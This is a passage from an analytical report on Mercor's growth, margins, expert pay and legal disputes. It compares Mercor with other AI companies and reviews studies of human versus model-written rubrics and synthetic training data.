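The lead at $1 million also looks small against earlier expectations. Moore and Andrusko (2025), in *What “Working” Means in the Era of AI Apps*, write that before AI, a best-in-class startup selling to businesses was expected to reach $1 million in ARR within 12 months, barely slower than the leading AI companies' median of 11. But no plausible correction for age or prices would fully explain the gap at $30 million, which is 18 months against 54.

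AI companies grow faster partly because they start charging earlier. Sands told the Financial Times, in remarks quoted by Wing VC, that they pay substantial computing costs from the beginning and are under pressure to earn money sooner. They also sell more widely, reaching customers in 42 countries in their first year, according to Josebachvili, compared with 25 for the fastest-growing SaaS companies a few years ago.

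### How well payments measure revenue

Stripe records payments, which can be higher or lower than revenue. If a customer pays $1,200 for a year's subscription, Stripe records $1,200 in one week, while the seller's accountants book $100 a month. Stripe doesn't record payments made outside its system, and large companies often pay big invoices by bank transfer. A business that moves existing customers onto Stripe will appear to grow. Payment data also leaves out costs, and an AI company can double its sales while losing money on each one.

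Stripe both measures the AI boom and profits from it. In August 2026 it told investors that 1 January had marked the "beginning of the singularity", meaning a turning point in long-term trends. *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026) also reports that AI and crypto companies' share of Stripe's revenue had more than doubled in a year. Stripe was buying OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different AI models, for more than $8 billion. The February letter came out alongside an offer to buy employees' shares at a $159 billion valuation. In the talk, Josebachvili recommended practices that Stripe sells tools for, such as accepting local payment methods.

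Stripe chooses which figures to publish, though none of this makes them wrong. The weekly index is the most trustworthy, because Stripe has published the method and will find it hard to hide a bad quarter. Its November figures already included unwelcome news, the slowdown.

### How Mercor compares

Mercor's early growth was fast, but not unusually so. It reached a $1 million run rate within nine months of its founding and $30 million after roughly 23 months. The typical leading AI company reached $30 million in 18 months, if the figure from the Sands interview is right.

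What sets Mercor apart is its growth after that:

| Period | Mercor | Stripe's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 2,100%, by Sacra's estimates | 120% for top AI companies |
| Autumn 2025 to autumn 2026 | About 500% | 103% for AI businesses overall |
| Latest months of 2026, at an annual pace | About 240% | About 80% for AI businesses overall |

Mercor's figures are run rates and Stripe's index measures payments, but the gaps between them are too large for this difference to matter much. Mercor would meet Stripe's definition of an AI business, which includes services built specifically to support AI companies. But Stripe may never have processed Mercor's payments, because an AI lab is unlikely to pay a bill of several million dollars by card.

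Stripe's explanations for fast growth do not fit Mercor very well. A company selling a $20 subscription in 42 countries grows by adding thousands of small customers, whereas Mercor grew mainly because a few labs multiplied their orders. That let it double its sales in about four months without finding a mass market, but it also means its growth could slow for reasons that would hardly show in Stripe's index.

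### Was Mercor's growth the fastest ever?

Foody told Lazarus that Mercor's growth from $1 million to $2 billion in ARR in 24 months was "the fastest growth trajectory ever". But in September 2025, 20VC, one of Mercor's investors, advertised growth from $1 million to $500 million in 17 months in the title of a podcast episode (*Mercor CEO & Co-Founder, Brendan Foody*, 2025). That would mean Mercor was at $1 million in April 2024 and took 26 months to reach $2 billion. By Sacra's dates, it took 30 months.

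Data on four other AI companies can help test whether AI startups grow faster than software companies did. Josebachvili's talk gave milestones for Anthropic, for Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and for Lovable, which builds apps from written instructions. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, by Hornstein and Weinberg, gives the figures for Handshake, Mercor's competitor.

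| Company | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $1 million | $2 billion | 24 to 30 months |
| Anthropic | Zero | $1 billion | 24 months |
| Anthropic | $1 billion | $30 billion | About 15 months |
| Cursor | Launch | $2 billion | Under 27 months |
| Lovable | Launch | $400 million | 16 months |
| Handshake (AI training only) | $5–10 million | Nearly $1 billion | About 12 months |

Anthropic grew to a $2 billion run rate about as fast as Mercor did. It had no revenue in January 2023 and a $1 billion run rate two years later. If it then grew at a constant percentage rate to $30 billion in April 2026, it passed $2 billion in about April 2025, 27 months after January 2023. If it took three months to reach $1 million, it went from there to $2 billion in 24 months, the same time Foody gives for Mercor.

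Anthropic clearly grew faster than Mercor at run rates above $1 billion. Mercor tripled its run rate in about seven months, from March to October 2026, but it would have grown nearly fivefold at Anthropic's average pace.

Cursor is harder to judge because its published times start at different points. Fortune (2025) reported that it went from nothing to $100 million in one year, while Stripe's letter from the previous month said it took three years to pass $100 million. Fortune was probably counting from Cursor's first sales and Stripe from the company's founding. By Josebachvili's count, Cursor reached $1 billion in under two years and $2 billion three months later. This is so close to Mercor's time that the choice of starting month could determine which company was faster.

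Lovable was ahead of Mercor early on. It reached $100 million in eight months, while Mercor took 11 months to grow from $1 million to $100 million. By 16 or 17 months the two were similar in size, with Lovable at $400 million and Mercor at $500 million.

Foody's case would be stronger if he counted from Mercor's founding. Mercor reached a $2 billion run rate three years and five months after it was founded. That is faster than Anthropic, founded in 2021, and probably faster than Cursor, which by Stripe's longer count took three years to reach $100 million. But Foody counted from $1 million, which leaves out more than a year of Mercor's history.

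Counting Mercor's revenue before it pays experts affects when it reached milestones more than how fast it grew. Mercor kept roughly the same share of its revenue at the start and end of the period, so its revenue grew about two-thousandfold with or without those payments. But revenue after paying experts reached an annual rate of $1 billion only in about October 2026, some 30 months after April 2024. Cursor's revenue reached $1 billion in under two years, but a fair comparison would also subtract Cursor's direct costs, which are heavy because it pays for the AI models behind its product.

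Handshake avoids this problem because it sells the same kind of work as Mercor and its figures are also gross. It began as a job site for college graduates and was 12 years old when Hornstein and Weinberg reported, citing two people familiar with its finances, that its annualised revenue from AI training had reached nearly $1 billion. A year earlier, a few months after that business started, the figure was $5 million to $10 million. Mercor took around 18 months to grow that much, probably passing $5 million to $10 million in the late summer of 2024 and reaching $1 billion in about March 2026. Handshake already had a large network of graduates to recruit from, and Foody could fairly object that a new line of business at an established company is not a startup. Still, over that range Mercor was not the fastest-growing seller of expert work to AI labs, and so not the fastest-growing company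 ever.

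## Will AI companies keep paying for human experts, and can Mercor's margin rise?

AI labs will probably keep paying for experts for at least the next few years, because models have so far been much worse than people at deciding what a good answer must contain. But the labs are likely to need fewer hours of routine work for each model they train. Mercor has told investors that its gross margin, which was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, will reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. Some increase is plausible, but little public evidence supports one that large.

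### What the forecast would be worth

By 茄子's account, Mercor expects the margin to rise because the company will be larger and will sell a different mix of services. On gross revenue of $3 billion a year, October's pace, the margins work out like this:

| Gross margin | Gross profit | Direct costs, mostly experts' pay | Customer's price for $100 of expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (second quarter of 2026) | $990 million | $2.01 billion | $149 |
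| 46% (forecast for 2027) | $1.38 billion | $1.62 billion | $185 |
| 56% (forecast for 2030) | $1.68 billion | $1.32 billion | $227 |

A margin of 46% would add $390 million a year to gross profit without any new sales. Reaching it would require direct costs to fall by about a fifth at current customer prices, or prices to rise by 24% at current direct costs.

The forecast rise in Mercor's margin is steepest at the start. The margin rose six points between 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. To meet the forecast, it would have to rise another 13 points by the end of 2027, then ten more in the three years after that.

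### Where a higher margin could come from

Selling the same work twice would raise the margin fastest. Suppose Mercor pays experts $670,000 to make a dataset and sells it to one lab for $1 million, for a margin of 33%. If a second customer then buys a copy at half price, revenue rises to $1.5 million, the cost stays the same and the margin rises to 55%.

Mercor's website lists "off-the-shelf data" and "data monetization", so it evidently wants to resell data, but it has not said how much it earns from either. Labs have a reason to refuse, because a dataset that a competitor can also buy gives them no advantage, and a lab that commissions one may insist on owning it. Deeptune's software should be easier to resell, because a copy of an office program can serve many customers while each keeps its own tasks secret. If software and ready-made data earned a margin of 80% and everything else stayed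 at 33%, they would have to make up 28% of revenue for Mercor's overall margin to reach 46%, and 49% of revenue for it to reach 56%.

Automation is further along, but Mercor's automated interviews mostly save its own staff's time. Staff time is an overhead cost, so saving it improves profit without changing the gross margin.

Automated checking could raise Mercor's gross margin if it replaced paid expert hours. Suppose one expert spends four hours writing a task and another spends an hour reviewing it, each earning $100 an hour. At a 33% margin, the customer pays $746. If software did the review and the price stayed the same, the margin would be 46%, before the cost of running the software. Foody says Mercor's heavy spending on AI models "pays for itself", but he gives no figure for expert hours saved.

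Of the possible changes to its business mix, Mercor talks most about selling evaluations to companies. According to Sacra, Mercor's enterprise product records how a company works, turns that into instructions for agents and uses the agents' failures to improve them. Software that does this for many companies could have a high margin, but someone with professional knowledge has to turn each company's own policies and standards into tests. Mercor hasn't published prices or margins for this work, so it is unknown whether it is more profitable than selling to the labs.

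Mercor could also pay experts a smaller share of what customers spend. Its margin rose after 2025, so the average share has already fallen, apparently without Mercor cutting average pay.

### What experts earn

In October 2026, recruiters' listings offered up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, up to $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* reports an average of $110 an hour at Mercor that month and cautions that listings do not show how often such work is available.

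Mercor's average pay was previously more than $85 an hour, and then more than $95. If the $110 figure is right and the margin was still 33%, customers were paying an average of about $164 an hour. The average can rise even if Mercor cuts pay rates, as long as it hires enough doctors in place of general workers.

Pay for general work has fallen in places. Breaking Even This Week, a newsletter about gig work, reports that effective pay on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for contractors, dropped from about $50 an hour to about $20. Scale also closed a team of generalists in Dallas in October 2025 to focus on technical and expert work.

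Rare knowledge doesn't guarantee high pay either. In December 2026, Mercor was offering geophysicists $80 to $90 an hour to test AI models on real data from mineral exploration, according to AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*. That is below Mercor's reported average, perhaps because the job was open to people in most countries.

### The Musen pay cut

The best-documented dispute over pay at Mercor concerns Musen, the Meta project that ended in November 2025, in which contractors analysed videos for services such as Instagram. Musen paid $21 an hour, and Mercor offered the workers a very similar project, Nova, at $16, or 24% less, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. More than 5,000 people worked on Musen at its peak. Several said Mercor had recently told them it would run until the end of the year, and one objected to Forbes that "you don't just dump thousands of people", as quoted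 in VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*.

Mercor said in its offer email that Nova would have steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours. A contractor would have needed 31% more hours to earn the same amount. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the work was temporary and project-based and that some details were inaccurate, but didn't say which.

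The effect on Mercor's margin depends on what the customer paid for Nova, which is not public. At Mercor's average margin for 2025, the customer would have paid about $29 for an hour on Musen. If the price stayed the same for Nova, the cut would have raised the margin from 27% to 44%. If the customer demanded a lower price, Mercor may have gained nothing.

People who train AI often complain that projects end suddenly. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature, describes a copywriter under the name Katya whose first Mercor project stopped after she had worked on it for two days. Days later, a manager announced that it was cancelled. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat.

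### Are the experts employees?

On 8 May 2026 a worker filed a proposed class action against Mercor in federal court in Texas. The suit alleges that Mercor wrongly classified more than 30,000 people as independent contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). By 10 June, Mercor had asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). That request concerns who should decide the case and leaves open whether the workers are employees. No ruling on it is publicly known.

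Scale AI has agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle a similar case in California while denying liability. The settlement, which a court has approved only provisionally, covers people who worked for Scale while living in the state between December 2020 and February 2026. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by a law firm that represents employees, explains the state's "ABC test". A worker counts as an employee unless the company proves all three of these:

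- The company does not control how the person does the work.
- The work is outside the company's usual business.
- The person runs an independent business of the same kind.

Mercor would struggle to meet the second condition because it sells expert work. The first could also be difficult, because Katya's contract required her to install monitoring software on her computer. California exempts some licensed professionals, including practising lawyers, from the test, so a court might treat a lawyer and a copywriter differently. The Texas case may depend on other rules.

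A settlement the size of Scale's would be minor for Mercor, but having to treat its experts as employees would be expensive. US employers pay 7.65% of most wages in Social Security and Medicare taxes. On $2.01 billion of annual pay, that would be about $154 million, which would lower Mercor's gross margin from 33% to 28% before any overtime or benefits. The actual tax bill would be lower because some of Mercor's experts live outside the United States.

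### Why labs might need fewer experts

Software can already do much of the grading. Paying an expert $110 an hour to spend six minutes grading each of the 16,000 attempts in Surge AI's Corecraft study would have cost $176,000. An automatic verifier only has to be written once, and the lab can reuse it as long as the tasks remain useful. 茄子 notes that some researchers expect training environments to replace human feedback for part of the work.

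Models can also draft the rubrics, or produce the example answers that people used to write. Such "synthetic data" costs very little. A lab that still wants people can hire them directly. Elon Musk's xAI has long employed its own "AI tutors". In September 2025 it dismissed about 500 generalists and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold.

### Why they might need more

A computer can check whether a program runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write standards for such work. Environments still need people to write the tasks and decide what the verifier should reward. Tasks also become too easy as models improve, and harder ones will generally take more expertise to write.

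Mercor also argues that AI benchmarks still barely cover most professions. Its paper *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches the tasks in 29 AI benchmarks to the US government's list of 923 occupations. Only 208 had at least one task covered by five or more test questions. They included five of the seven legal occupations but only 12 of the 89 in the group containing doctors and nurses. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

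That 90% figure overstates the gap. Mercor chose the 29 benchmarks, left out those that models had already mastered, and acknowledges that any incomplete list makes coverage look too low. The map also covers only tests, not the private data labs train on. A gap also doesn't mean that anyone will pay to fill it, since much of the uncovered work is physical or earns too little to interest a lab.

The map lists 18,797 work tasks, of which 924 are covered. If labs bought 100 training tasks for each of the others at $1,000 apiece, a price in the middle of the range people in the industry quote, they would spend roughly $1.8 billion. That is about seven months of Mercor's sales at October's pace. At 1,000 training tasks each, they would spend roughly $18 billion. Uncovered professions could therefore support the business for years, but only if labs want a lot of material for each or keep replacing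 it.

### How model-written rubrics compare with human ones

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested in *RubricBench* whether AI models can write good rubrics. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers to questions about coding, science, safety and everyday matters, and favoured pairs in which the worse answer looked better, for instance by being longer or more confident. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two. AI models then had to pick the answer that people preferred, using no rubric, a rubric they wrote themselves, or the human one.

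| Model acting as judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The weakest judge using a human-written rubric did better than the strongest judge using a rubric it generated itself. Extra computing power hardly helped. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it generated, but reached 75.4% with just two criteria picked at random from a human-written rubric.

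In one example of what the models missed, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded an answer that assumed 3%.

This is good evidence that people add something, but weaker evidence for paying $110 an hour. The questions were mostly general, and Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that would mislead a model. The models they tested are also at least a generation behind today's best. The gap was 27 points for GPT-4o-mini and 22 for Gemini 3 Pro, so it was closing slowly if at all, but newer models could have narrowed it further.

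*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and comes from Handshake AI, one of Mercor's main competitors. The researchers had a model draft five rubrics for a task and kept the one that best separated a strong model's answers from a weak model's. The model then looked for missing requirements and removed criteria that a poor answer could satisfy. The researchers ranked many models' answers twice, once with these rubrics and once with rubrics written by professionals such as doctors and bankers. The two rankings agreed 9% more closely than when the automatic rubrics came from the best earlier method. A small model trained on Rubricon's medical rubrics scored 4.5% higher than one trained on the strongest automatic alternative.

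Both figures compare one automatic method with another, and Tkachenko and colleagues still call expert rubrics "the gold standard". They suggest that experts could edit the machine's drafts, which would keep experts in the process but could greatly reduce their hours. If a rubric takes two hours to write and half an hour to correct, a lab needs a quarter of the expert time for each one.

Two earlier training studies also favour combining human and model input. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), models trained on human rubrics did better than models trained on synthetic ones on seven of nine measures, and adding criteria that a model found during training improved the results further. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that model-written rubrics worked better when the model could see a reference answer, so an expert who writes only that answer may provide much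 of the value.

### When synthetic data is the better buy

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic training data by spending the same budget on each. Most comparisons use equal numbers of examples, which ignores the difference in price. The researchers trained three small open models to give helpful answers and to summarise posts, using pairs of answers in which a person or a model had marked the better one. A human-labelled pair cost an estimated $1.30, and a synthetic pair for the helpfulness task cost about one cent.

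Human data never outperformed synthetic data at equal cost. The models got most of the benefit of synthetic data from the first few hundred dollars' worth. Human data did better only on helpfulness, for two of the three models, and only when the researchers spent $13,000 on it. On summaries, it never matched synthetic data.

The $1.30 is the price for crowdworkers, who need no professional training. The study is therefore bad news for suppliers of general labelling but offers little evidence about contract lawyers. Synthetic material did much worse in specialised fields. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) trained models on a general set of instructions, with and without synthetic data for fields such as law, medicine and finance, and found that adding it often lowered their scores. Some methods improved results in law and finance, so a great deal depends on how well the data is made. These models were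 also small, and a lab can generate better data with its own best model.

Together, the studies suggest that experts will do less of the writing and grading and more of the deciding and correcting. Total demand for experts could still grow if labs train on many more kinds of work.

### Who would keep the savings?

Automation raises Mercor's margin only if its prices fall more slowly than its costs. Suppose a rubric takes two hours of expert work at $110 an hour, so Mercor pays $220 and charges the customer $328. If a model's draft halves the hours and the price stays the same, Mercor's margin rises to 66%. But if a competitor uses the same method and offers the rubric for $164, Mercor may have to match it. Its margin would then return to 33%, and its gross profit per rubric would fall from $108 to $54, so it would have to sell twice as many rubrics to earn the same gross profit.

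Mercor has capable competitors for these contracts, including Surge, Scale, Handshake and micro1. Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training rose from $550 million to nearly $1 billion, according to Hornstein and Weinberg. Customers can also leave quickly, as happened at Scale in 2025.

The same companies compete for experts. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects the hourly rates on public job boards, and on 4 December 2026 it covered 3,988 open roles. These are median advertised rates for roles open to US residents:

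| Kind of work | Rates |
|---|---|
| Law, medicine and finance | Surge $300, Volga Partners $24 |
| Mathematics and science | micro1 $90, Handshake $75 |
| Safety testing | Handshake $95, Mercor $50 |

The jobs within each row differ, so Surge's $300 may be for unusually senior people. Still, a lawyer can register with several platforms and take the best offer, which limits how far Mercor can cut pay for the people its customers want most.

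A higher margin would also give labs more reason to hire experts themselves. If a lab spends $300 million a year with Mercor, Mercor earns about $99 million in gross profit at today's margin and would earn $168 million at 56%. The lab could build a large recruiting team with that money, though it would have to find work for the team between projects.

So far the labs do not seem to have bargained hard. No lab is known to have published its budget for expert data, but their suppliers' sales suggest spending was still rising quickly in 2026. Mercor's margin rose while its competitors were also growing, so customers evidently cared more about getting the work done than about the price. If the labs' budgets stopped growing, they would look more closely at what they pay above the experts' wages. Mercor has not yet had to defend a 33% margin under those conditions, let alone 46%.
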